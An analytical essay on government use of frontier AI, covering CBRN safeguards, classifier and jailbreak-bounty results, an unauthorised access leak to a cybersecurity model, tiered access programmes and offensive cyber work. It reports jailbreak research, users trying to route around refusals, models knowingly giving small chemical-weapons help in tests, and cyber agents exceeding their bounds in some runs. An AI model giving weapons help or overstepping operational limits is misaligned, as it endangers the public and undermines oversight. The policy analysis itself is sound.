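In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its cybersecurity model Mythos to about 40 companies, but a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly got in on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup, to guess where the model was. They had reportedly not used it for cyber attacks, but they had been using it since that day and still had access when the story was published.

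Anthropic said it was investigating access through an outside vendor's environment. EM360Tech reported that the company had no evidence that the activity had affected its own systems or spread beyond that vendor. Nobody is known to have copied the weights, so Anthropic could still end the access once it had found the accounts, whereas a government could not cut off access to a stolen copy of its variant.

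The Mythos customers were companies, and guessing an online address won't give anyone access to an air-gapped system, so the incident is a closer parallel for unclassified government systems and the contractors who connect to them. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. That fits the calculation, in which every additional user or site adds some chance of a leak. His further claim that China must already have got in too is a guess.

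Contractors can also make misuse possible by accident. IBTimes UK reported that an Accenture contractor had allegedly linked a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon system. Background checks on the contractor would not show whether the agent was secure.

A classified site may protect the weights better than a commercial one because it has guards, cleared administrators and no internet connection. But NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum, encourages agencies to share models across separate networks. If each of ten sites had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its copy in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 1%, the figure in the invented example. So even a well-guarded site can raise the overall risk if it holds an additional copy.

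The harm from a theft also depends on what the thief could get elsewhere. Senior American officials have accused Chinese companies of "stealing" through distillation, which requires only access to the public service. Transformer's commentary on the dispute, *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, raises the concern that these companies also tend to release their weights, which could spread dangerous abilities to terrorists and other non-state groups. Stealing a government variant adds little if an equally capable model without safeguards is free to download, but it matters a great deal if the variant is well ahead of anything available. The government is likely to want the most advanced models.

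### The data that would settle the question

Suppliers and agencies could publish some of the missing numbers without revealing any operations. They could give the number of people who can use each government variant, how many have looser biological or chemical settings, and the share of dangerous test questions that each version answers. An outside assessor with a clearance could check the figures. These would establish the number of users and give a reasonable estimate of the share of misuse attempts that are not stopped.

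Estimating intent requires someone to read the logs. A team with access to Claude Gov's risk scores could investigate a random sample of high-scoring sessions and count how many had no legitimate purpose. The supplier could do the same for its public service. The comparison would be fair only if both counts used the same scoring and the same definition of a legitimate purpose, because biodefence staff trigger many more false alarms.

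Counting attempted attacks would work much better for the large portal than for the specialists. A statistical rule of thumb is that if nobody in a group of *n* people does something, the true rate is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If reviewers found no attempted attack among two million portal users in a year, the annual rate would probably be below about 1 in 670,000, assuming they would have noticed one. That is close to the example's guess of one in a million.

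For a thousand biodefence staff, ten years without an incident would only bring the limit down to about 1 in 3,300. Confirming the example's guess of 1 in 100,000 would take 300 years. Records from many laboratories and countries, including those of lost clearances, thefts of material and foiled attacks, could shorten that. But a supplier deciding this year about a small expert group will not have a reliable figure for intent. It should probably choose safeguards that would still be adequate if the pessimistic guess were right, such as named accounts, looser settings only for the subjects a person works on, and prompt human review.

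Guarding against leaks requires security tests at every site that holds a copy of the model, including attempts by a hired team to steal the weights. Agencies would keep the details secret, but they could tell the supplier and the relevant congressional committees how many sites there are and how many passed.

Institutional misuse is the hardest kind to measure because the agency under suspicion usually holds the evidence. An inspector general could look for cases where staff objected to an order, or where a model refused and someone then had the refusal removed. A low count of such cases would be reassuring only if the inspector had been free to choose which files to open.

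## Biological, chemical and nuclear information

Defence agencies employ people whose lawful work depends on information that misuse safeguards withhold from the public. Scientists who test whether a vaccine still works against a new strain of a disease have to know what makes that strain dangerous. Inspectors at pesticide plants have to recognise equipment better suited to making nerve agents. Doctors who develop antidotes have to study how poisons act on the body.

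Civilian medicine has the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The Irish Times (2026) quotes Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, as saying that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make the antidote or vaccine.

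A classifier can't distinguish an honest question about a pathogen from a dishonest one with the same wording, so the supplier has to rely on what the customer knows about its own scientists. But governments are also among the few customers with the money and laboratories to use a good answer to build a weapon.

### How the filters work and what they catch

To train a classifier, Anthropic writes a "constitution" that lists which kinds of content to allow and which to block. This is separate from the constitution of general principles that it uses to train Claude. A language model then uses these rules to write a large set of invented conversations, and the classifier learns from them to distinguish allowed content from blocked content.

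*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described the first version, which had one filter for the prompt and another for the answer. In Anthropic's automated tests, the filters cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

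A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a design that needs much less computation. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can check every conversation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it passed about 5.5% of conversations to a separate classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. The system then adds the two scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and flags the conversation if the total is too high.

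The probe was hard to train because it has to score an answer as it is being written, but each training example has only one label for the whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin innocently. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the points where the probe's score for harm was highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words), so that a single alarming term wouldn't stop an answer.

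Paid attackers then looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN test questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Cost, with the older design at 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
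|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and convincing. The improvement against jailbreaks is less certain because the attackers found so few. With one success in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the older design's measured rate. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though this took automated tools and a lot of effort.

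Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse as well. Two jailbreaks tested on Claude Opus 4 cut its score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A specialist could often tell which parts of a garbled answer were wrong, but a novice hardly could, so this side effect gives the least protection against the people best able to use the answer.

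The refusal rates are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens. If one request in 2,000 came from a biodefence laboratory and the filter blocked all of those requests and no others, the average refusal rate would be 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and a laboratory would notice such errors even if the average stayed low.

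Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how much a cautious supplier may block. Anthropic had concluded that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so at launch it diverted almost all biology queries to a weaker model. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%, mainly for health and classroom questions. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so the update did little to help biodefence specialists.

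Developers can't rely on trained refusals alone. In some tests where Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

### A nuclear filter that needed the state's knowledge

Much of the biology a filter must cover is in scientific journals, so a company can write the rules with outside experts. But governments classify much of what a company would need to know to recognise a revealing question about nuclear weapons. For this reason, in April 2024 Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's warheads.

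NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, written at a classification level that the company's team was allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025.

NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other its real data. Instead, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA checked the results. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

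Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons, since missing 5.2% of them lowered the overall accuracy by 3.8 points. Only about 80 prompts were therefore harmless, so by the 3/*n* rule of thumb, the true false-alarm rate could have been almost 4%.

Even a low false-positive rate matters when real attempts are rare. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 came from somebody trying to build a weapon, and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about 100 innocent conversations for each real attempt. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that it can be hard to tell a nuclear researcher from somebody who wants to learn how to build a bomb.

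In use, the classifier flagged some innocent conversations, including ones about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging but modest evidence, because the testers used deliberately alarming prompts.

Nobody without the right clearance can judge whether the list of warning signs is complete. NNSA may have left out a sign because listing it would reveal a secret, and Anthropic would then not know what its filter was missing. NNSA is also a possible customer, and its weapons laboratories would constantly set off the filter if they used Claude for their main work.

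### What the treaties and American law forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and the United States is a party to it. Under Article I, members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

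The treaty's exception for protective purposes appears only in the paragraph on germs and toxins. A laboratory may keep a dangerous germ to test a vaccine, but the treaty has no such exception for building a germ bomb to study it.

The American criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 175, puts the exception in a definition instead. Anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", or who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so, faces up to life imprisonment. The statute defines "for use as a weapon" to exclude prophylactic, protective, "bona fide research" and other peaceful purposes, and here the exception covers delivery systems too. A second offence, which Congress added in October 2001, covers possession of an agent whose type or quantity such a purpose doesn't reasonably justify.

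An "any lawful use" contract doesn't entitle the Department of Defense to a model's help with a biological weapon. A supplier that knowingly helped a foreign government make one could face prosecution.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar test of purpose, and it allows research on protection against chemical weapons. It is stricter in practice because it limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals and has international inspectors, which the biological treaty lacks. A defence laboratory may still make small amounts of nerve agent to test masks and antidotes, so its questions to a model about nerve agents can be lawful.

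Unlike developing biological or chemical weapons, designing nuclear warheads is lawful work for NNSA's laboratories, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state. Terms permitting "any lawful use" would cover that work, and the main legal limits on sharing the knowledge come from secrecy law.

All these rules govern purposes, materials and devices, and they give little guidance on which explanations a model may write. Even an agency that obeys every treaty has a reason to keep a filter for most of its staff, because an answer that is lawful for the scientist who receives it can still be disastrous if it leaks.

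### Three secret American projects

The protective exception is most open to dispute when applied to threat characterisation, which means studying or recreating a weapon to find out how dangerous it would be. Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad disclosed three such projects in The New York Times on 4 September 2001.

In Project Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs because it feared that other countries might acquire the design. The model lacked a fuse and other parts of a working weapon. Officials disagreed about whether the Biological Weapons Convention allowed the project. The wording of Article I supported those who objected, because its paragraph on weapons makes no exception for protective purposes. The agency could answer that it had not designed the device "for hostile purposes".

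In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ-production plant in Nevada with equipment that anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same without being detected. The plant produced only harmless bacteria. The project is the easiest of the three to defend, although it required people to work out how a terrorist would build such a plant.

Project Jefferson was a Defense Intelligence Agency plan to reproduce a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had created, and to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. The project had not yet produced the strain when the newspaper reported the plan. If soldiers might face such a strain, the military has a strong reason to find out whether the vaccine protects them. But the test requires making the strain first, and a foreign government could not easily tell that research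 from a weapons programme. Critics also pointed out that the United States had left the projects out of the biodefence declarations that treaty members exchange each year.

An agency planning something like Jefferson today could ask a frontier model to help. The agency's own lawyers would presumably decide that the purpose was protective, and an "any lawful use" clause would then require the supplier to allow the request. A classifier might still block it, because it would look like an attempt to make a pathogen more dangerous.

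Foreign military scientists already send requests of this kind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted up to August. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that one person affiliated with a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work on making a virus spread more easily and escape immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which conceal a user's location. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

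Anthropic blocked these users without establishing that they were making weapons, and it withheld their names partly because exposure could harm legitimate research. An American biodefence laboratory and the foreign institute might send very similar requests, and both might describe their purpose as protective. A supplier that helps one and blocks the other is relying on its trust in the institution, or on its own government's opinion of it. That may be the right policy, but the supplier cannot make this judgment from the prompt alone.

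### Who gains most from a model's help

Filters are worth their drawbacks only if a model gives people something they couldn't get from textbooks, websites or colleagues. The best controlled evidence about novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models, on laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

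The result counts against the strongest claims about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial would have missed a doubling of the success rate more often than not. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also more than a year out of date. Novices struggle with manual skills that a written answer can't teach them.

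Trained scientists already have those skills. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though the company judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. The two findings are compatible because they concern different people and models a year apart. The June finding is the company's own assessment, and nobody has published a comparable randomised trial with experts.

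Civilian research gives some idea of how much frontier models help experts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, and that nearly half of the designs worked when two outside organisations tested them, compared with a usual rate of 10–15%. This kind of design is an early step in developing many medicines. The result doesn't measure help with weapons, but it suggests that the newest models can save a well-equipped laboratory a good deal of trial and error.

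State laboratories are about as well resourced as any user could be. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which concluded that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. According to Anthropic, it aimed its older filters mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, because tests showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

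The trial with novices therefore gives little reassurance to a supplier choosing settings for a military laboratory. The laboratory's staff are likely to gain more from the model than novices, whether they use it for defensive work or for anything else.

### Access programmes for life scientists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet some users for access to advanced capabilities. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. OpenAI's filters still block content associated with weaponisation, and its usage policies still apply.

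OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets the terms of a related programme for its mainline models. A customer may use the access only for the projects in its approved application, which can include vaccines, medical countermeasures and biosecurity. The customer must attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls on insiders, and a named person responsible for monitoring insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion. One clause makes an exception for government bodies that can't legally promise to cover OpenAI's losses, so the company evidently expects public agencies to apply.

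A supplier's right to suspend access would be awkward for a defence laboratory, because NSPM-11 restricts suppliers' power to cut off systems that agencies depend on. The laboratory would probably need a separate agreement.

OpenAI's most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, is available only to approved organisations. On 29 May 2026 the company launched a biodefence programme around it (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). The programme extends access to selected US government and allied partners with approved public-health and biodefence missions, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs nuclear weapons, is working with OpenAI on medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a major contractor to the Department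 of Defense, intends to use GPT-Rosalind in a platform for screening enzymes, whose stated purposes include "emerging biothreat characterization".

Anthropic instead offers one model with two sets of safeguards, to the public as Fable and to vetted users as Mythos. HLTH (2026) reported in June that selected biology researchers were already using Mythos 5 with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic then developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. The programme loosens the biological safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place.

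By November, life scientists could apply for the newer Mythos 5.2 through the programme. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, but it is introducing a system that monitors data stored in the customer's own infrastructure (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). That system would suit a defence laboratory better, though Anthropic would see less.

No public document shows a developer lifting all its CBRN safeguards for a defence customer. The access OpenAI gives biodefence partners comes closest, because it includes threat characterisation at a laboratory with close military ties. But OpenAI says it maintains safety and accountability controls appropriate to the model, and it has not announced that it will answer questions about making weapons. Anthropic's published exceptions for government apply only to ASL-2 models and keep the ban on designing weapons. The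 disputed contract wording about "minimal refusal rates" doesn't specify a subject area.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because such a change would appear in classified contracts and redacted annexes. The first participants in Anthropic's programme are also unnamed, so some of them could be defence laboratories. Public evidence indicates that developers have relaxed biological filters for vetted research, including some biodefence research, but outsiders do not know how far this goes on military networks.

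### Four options for a defence laboratory

The choices are easiest to compare using one example. A military laboratory with 50 scientists wants to know whether the vaccine given to soldiers would protect against a new strain of a disease. The laboratory's parent department has two million other users.

If the supplier kept the full public safeguards for everyone, the other two million people would lose almost nothing, but the scientists would get refusals or answers from a weaker model on most of their real work. If their rivals in another country have a permissive model, the vaccine might arrive later than it should.

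The supplier could also exempt the laboratory's named accounts from part of the filter. It can limit the exemption to one subject, such as the disease in question, and keep the filters in place for the rest of the department. Trained refusals may still block some legitimate questions.

In its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic lists exploiting trusted users' exemptions as one way an attacker could get sustained help, but considers it unlikely. Anthropic also acknowledges that the protections are weaker where a little guidance is enough, as it may be for an expert. A supplier should therefore think further before applying Anthropic's judgment of likelihood to the 50 scientists.

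The third option is a separate biodefence model, along the lines of GPT-Rosalind. The developer can train it on specialist data and teach it to answer the laboratory's questions properly, which removing a filter can't do. Outside assessors would also have a specific product to test. But as with any government variant, anyone who uses or steals the model gets the looser behaviour. Anthropic's arrangement avoids creating a second, more dangerous set of weights, but because Fable and Mythos are the same model, anyone who stole the public version would also have the restricted one.

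Finally, the department could have the filters removed for all its users. This option is the simplest to run, and it would satisfy an official who thinks no company should withhold a lawful answer. But it would give two million people a capability that almost none of them need, and an exemption could give the 50 scientists the same access. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't require removing the filters, since the department can keep one for its own protection and decide for itself who is exempt.

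For this laboratory, the exemption by name and subject is the best starting point, provided someone outside the project reviews the logs promptly. If trained refusals still block too much of the work, a separate model would be the next step.

The exemption should not automatically extend to creating a more dangerous strain to test the vaccine against it, the kind of work that started the argument over Jefferson. A sensible contract would require treaty lawyers who don't report to a project's sponsors to approve each such project separately in writing, with notice to the congressional committees that oversee the agency. The supplier would need to see only the approval, and could keep the filter on until it arrived.

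## Offensive and defensive cyber capabilities

No treaty comparable to the Biological Weapons Convention bans states from breaking into one another's computers, and American law (10 U.S.C. § 394) expressly provides for military operations in cyberspace, including secret ones. A supplier that won't help a defence ministry get into an enemy's air-defence network is therefore refusing to support a lawful mission that an "any lawful use" contract would cover.

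As in biology, defenders and attackers need much of the same information. To repair a flaw in a program, someone must first find it and often prove that an attacker could exploit it. AI developers have therefore concentrated on who receives this information.

### One model under two names

The clearest case of tiered access is the model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, Fable's classifiers pass risky cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted cyber defenders who use Mythos get the stronger model's answers to cybersecurity requests.

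The classifiers block a wide range of offensive cyber work, and in tests where nobody tried to evade them, they stopped Fable from making any progress on it. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic admits that the classifiers also block harmless requests. The weaker model takes over in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but security engineers presumably encounter it far more often than most users.

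Anthropic released Mythos first to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It had started the programme in April with an earlier version, Mythos Preview. Anthropic plans to add users "in consultation with the US government", which gives the government some influence over who else gets a capability that its own agencies want.

### Daybreak and the limits on Astra

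OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary access, plus separate terms for governments. The table is based on the programme rules in force in November 2026 and the contract terms on OpenAI's application form.

| Access | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Secure code review, patching, general defensive work | Specialised cyber models and reduced refusals |
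| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several general models, for defensive work | Reduced refusals on Astra; specialised cyber models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, after stronger checks | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on Astra | GPT-6 Cyber without separate approval; testing systems without permission |
| Government Trusted Access for Cyber | Approved users who support a government defensive mission, including contractors | Not specified in the published terms | Offensive operations, unauthorised access, sabotage |

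Individuals who apply for Blue must prove their identity and use a physical security key. A paid contract doesn't guarantee access to either tier. By September, Daybreak had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including defence and law-enforcement bodies, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

A customer's red team may attack a system to test it only if the customer owns the system or has the owner's explicit permission. A military hacker may have legal authority from his own government, but he does not have permission from the owner of the foreign network. This rule separates security testing from cyber operations better than any list of forbidden techniques could, because the two share many techniques.

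OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model, completed 1.5% of a set of advanced requests. The Blue tier, which removes the filters around the model, raised this only to 2.0%. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Trained refusals therefore did nearly all the blocking on these requests, and an agency that negotiated only an exemption from the filters would have gained very little. OpenAI chose the requests itself, and the exemption may matter much more for routine defensive work.

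GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's standard for a Critical cyber capability. A model meets this standard if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI promised the model's advanced cyber features to a small group of testers first and to Blue customers later. Blue customers were still waiting for them in November. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk than from the general public, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

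On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research and also rated Critical. Only selected Red customers could use it at first. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour fits the user's authorisation and limits requests that could severely harm essential services.

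### Mythos at the National Security Agency

Two sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview by April 2026, and one said that others in its parent department were using the model too. The department was telling a court at the time that Anthropic's products endangered national security. Anthropic had named only 12 of the roughly 40 organisations with access to the model.

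Nobody has published the terms on which the NSA uses Mythos. The agency could have a purely defensive reason to use it, because its director oversees the protection of the government's classified and military systems, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on a presidential memorandum. Other organisations with access mostly scanned their own software for flaws. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and Semafor relayed a report that it was using Mythos for hacking, apparently for offensive purposes. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's account of about six Anthropic engineers working at the agency, says offensive use remains unconfirmed.

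Offensive use wouldn't necessarily have broken Anthropic's rules. By January, the company's policy for Department of Defense work allowed offensive cyber operations, although it is unclear whether that policy covered Mythos. Offensive use would, however, be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for restricting the model, that its offensive abilities were too dangerous for a wider release.

On 1 May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk but that Mythos was a "separate national security moment". His remark did not confirm that the Pentagon used the model, and the Reuters story in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had access to the preview.

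His two positions can be partly reconciled. If Anthropic withdrew a tool for scanning software, the department would lose some time, whereas people could die if a model refused a task during a raid. But the department had also argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model. That fear ought to be greater for a tool that searches the government's own systems for flaws, because a corrupted scanner could hide the worst ones. Either the officials who approved the NSA's use thought sabotage unlikely, or they considered unpatched flaws the greater danger.

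### Other government users and their terms

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* relays an Axios report that OpenAI showed an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to officials from across the US government, including national-security agencies, on 21 April. The company was also starting to brief the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

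| Recipient | What it received | Stated purpose | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Mythos Preview | None stated | Anonymous sources |
| British counterparts of the NSA | Mythos Preview, through the AI Security Institute | None stated | The British bodies |
| Unnamed parts of the US government | Astra's full cyber capabilities | Protecting critical infrastructure | OpenAI |
| NATO's communications agency | Advanced OpenAI cyber models | Protecting allied networks | OpenAI and NATO |
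| The EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland | OpenAI cyber models | Finding and fixing flaws | OpenAI |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation | Daybreak | Protecting civilian infrastructure | OpenAI |

The entry on Astra comes from a company spokesperson quoted in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The European entries come from OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

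Every purpose in the table is defensive. The closest publicly known link to offensive use is Crossed Swords, a NATO-affiliated exercise that has long trained specialists who play the attacking side. In 2026, its participants built AI agents for cyber operations with Daybreak. Exercises take place on networks set up for them, so this use fits OpenAI's rule about permission.

OpenAI's published application form includes government terms that prohibit all offensive operations and let OpenAI suspend an agency's access at its sole discretion. Yet OpenAI's February agreement for classified networks allows all lawful purposes, which would include a lawful attack. The two documents may cover different products. No published document settles which terms would apply if the department wanted GPT-6 Cyber on a classified network, so the parties would have to decide. The department excluded another supplier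 over its restrictions, even though that supplier had accepted offensive cyber work, which OpenAI forbids in its programme for government cyber defenders.

### The Cyber Command contract

US Cyber Command, the military's organisation for fighting in cyberspace, has its own $3.5 million contract with OpenAI. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that this was OpenAI's largest publicly recorded payout from the federal government. The Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under the better-known prototype agreement, which has a $200 million ceiling. Few people noticed the Cyber Command contract because the main federal spending website doesn't have to list agreements of this type, and the database that does list them requires a login.

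The procurement record describes the work as "AI platform training", which most naturally means teaching staff to use AI tools, though it could cover more. The record doesn't show that OpenAI's models were used in an attack. Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian communications at the start of the war with Iran in February, but the language model in the military's targeting system during that campaign was Anthropic's.

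The contract was active on 2 March, when OpenAI announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. The announcement was technically consistent with the contract, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But the same officer has traditionally led both Cyber Command and the NSA, so a reader could easily have thought that OpenAI was less involved in this work than it was. Paul Nakasone, who once led both, sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI did not answer Poulson's question about how it had handled any conflict of interest.

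### Should suppliers support attacks?

Supporters of offensive work can argue that a state able to hit back, or to disable an attacker's servers first, may deter some attacks, and that jamming a radio network with software kills fewer people than bombing it. But a secret capability deters nobody, and revealing how it works lets the enemy repair the flaw it exploits. In the Iranian case, the cyber attack prepared the way for bombing and did not replace it.

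A better-supported argument is that vetted users should get powerful models early, so that they can fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of a widely used brand of router. The manufacturer released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Two EU bodies used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine.

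Patching flaws early helps defence but can conflict with offensive operations. An agency that finds a flaw in a common operating system can report it, which makes everyone safer, or keep it for an operation and leave its own country's hospitals and banks exposed. The US government has a process for weighing that choice case by case. OpenAI's published government terms forbid offensive operations but don't expressly require an agency to report the flaws it finds.

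The low cost of finding software flaws strengthens the case for reporting them. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a search cost of $1.2 million, or about $2,000 for each previously unknown flaw. Outsiders have verified little of this. If it is roughly right, a rival could soon find the same flaws for a similar price, and a secret stockpile would quickly lose its value. Semafor puts the best open-source models less than a year behind the leading ones.

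Attack tools also spread beyond their original users. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used a tool widely believed to have leaked from the NSA. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A supplier that helps build such tools can't recall them, and a target that discovers one may be able to study and reuse it.

Escalation is harder to measure. A government that finds foreign software in its power grid can't easily tell whether the intruder wants to spy or to cut the power. An AI agent might also go further than its operator intended. In OpenAI's tests without the usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. Even the lower rate amounts to seven in 10,000 runs, and in a real operation one of those could affect a hospital's network.

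These objections justify stricter conditions on offensive work than on defensive work, such as human approval of each target and a duty to report flaws in software that civilians also use, but they don't require every supplier to refuse every lawful operation. They are strongest against agents that choose their own targets.

### What would show that tiered access works

Tiered access has to keep attackers out, and its record is already mixed, since outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April. Suppliers could hire testers to apply under false identities and publish how many get through. They could also publish how many approved accounts they suspended for misuse and how long each case took to detect. Suppose OpenAI found no misuse among 2,000 approved organisations in a year. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or three organisations,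 and even one organisation misusing the strongest model could do a lot of damage.

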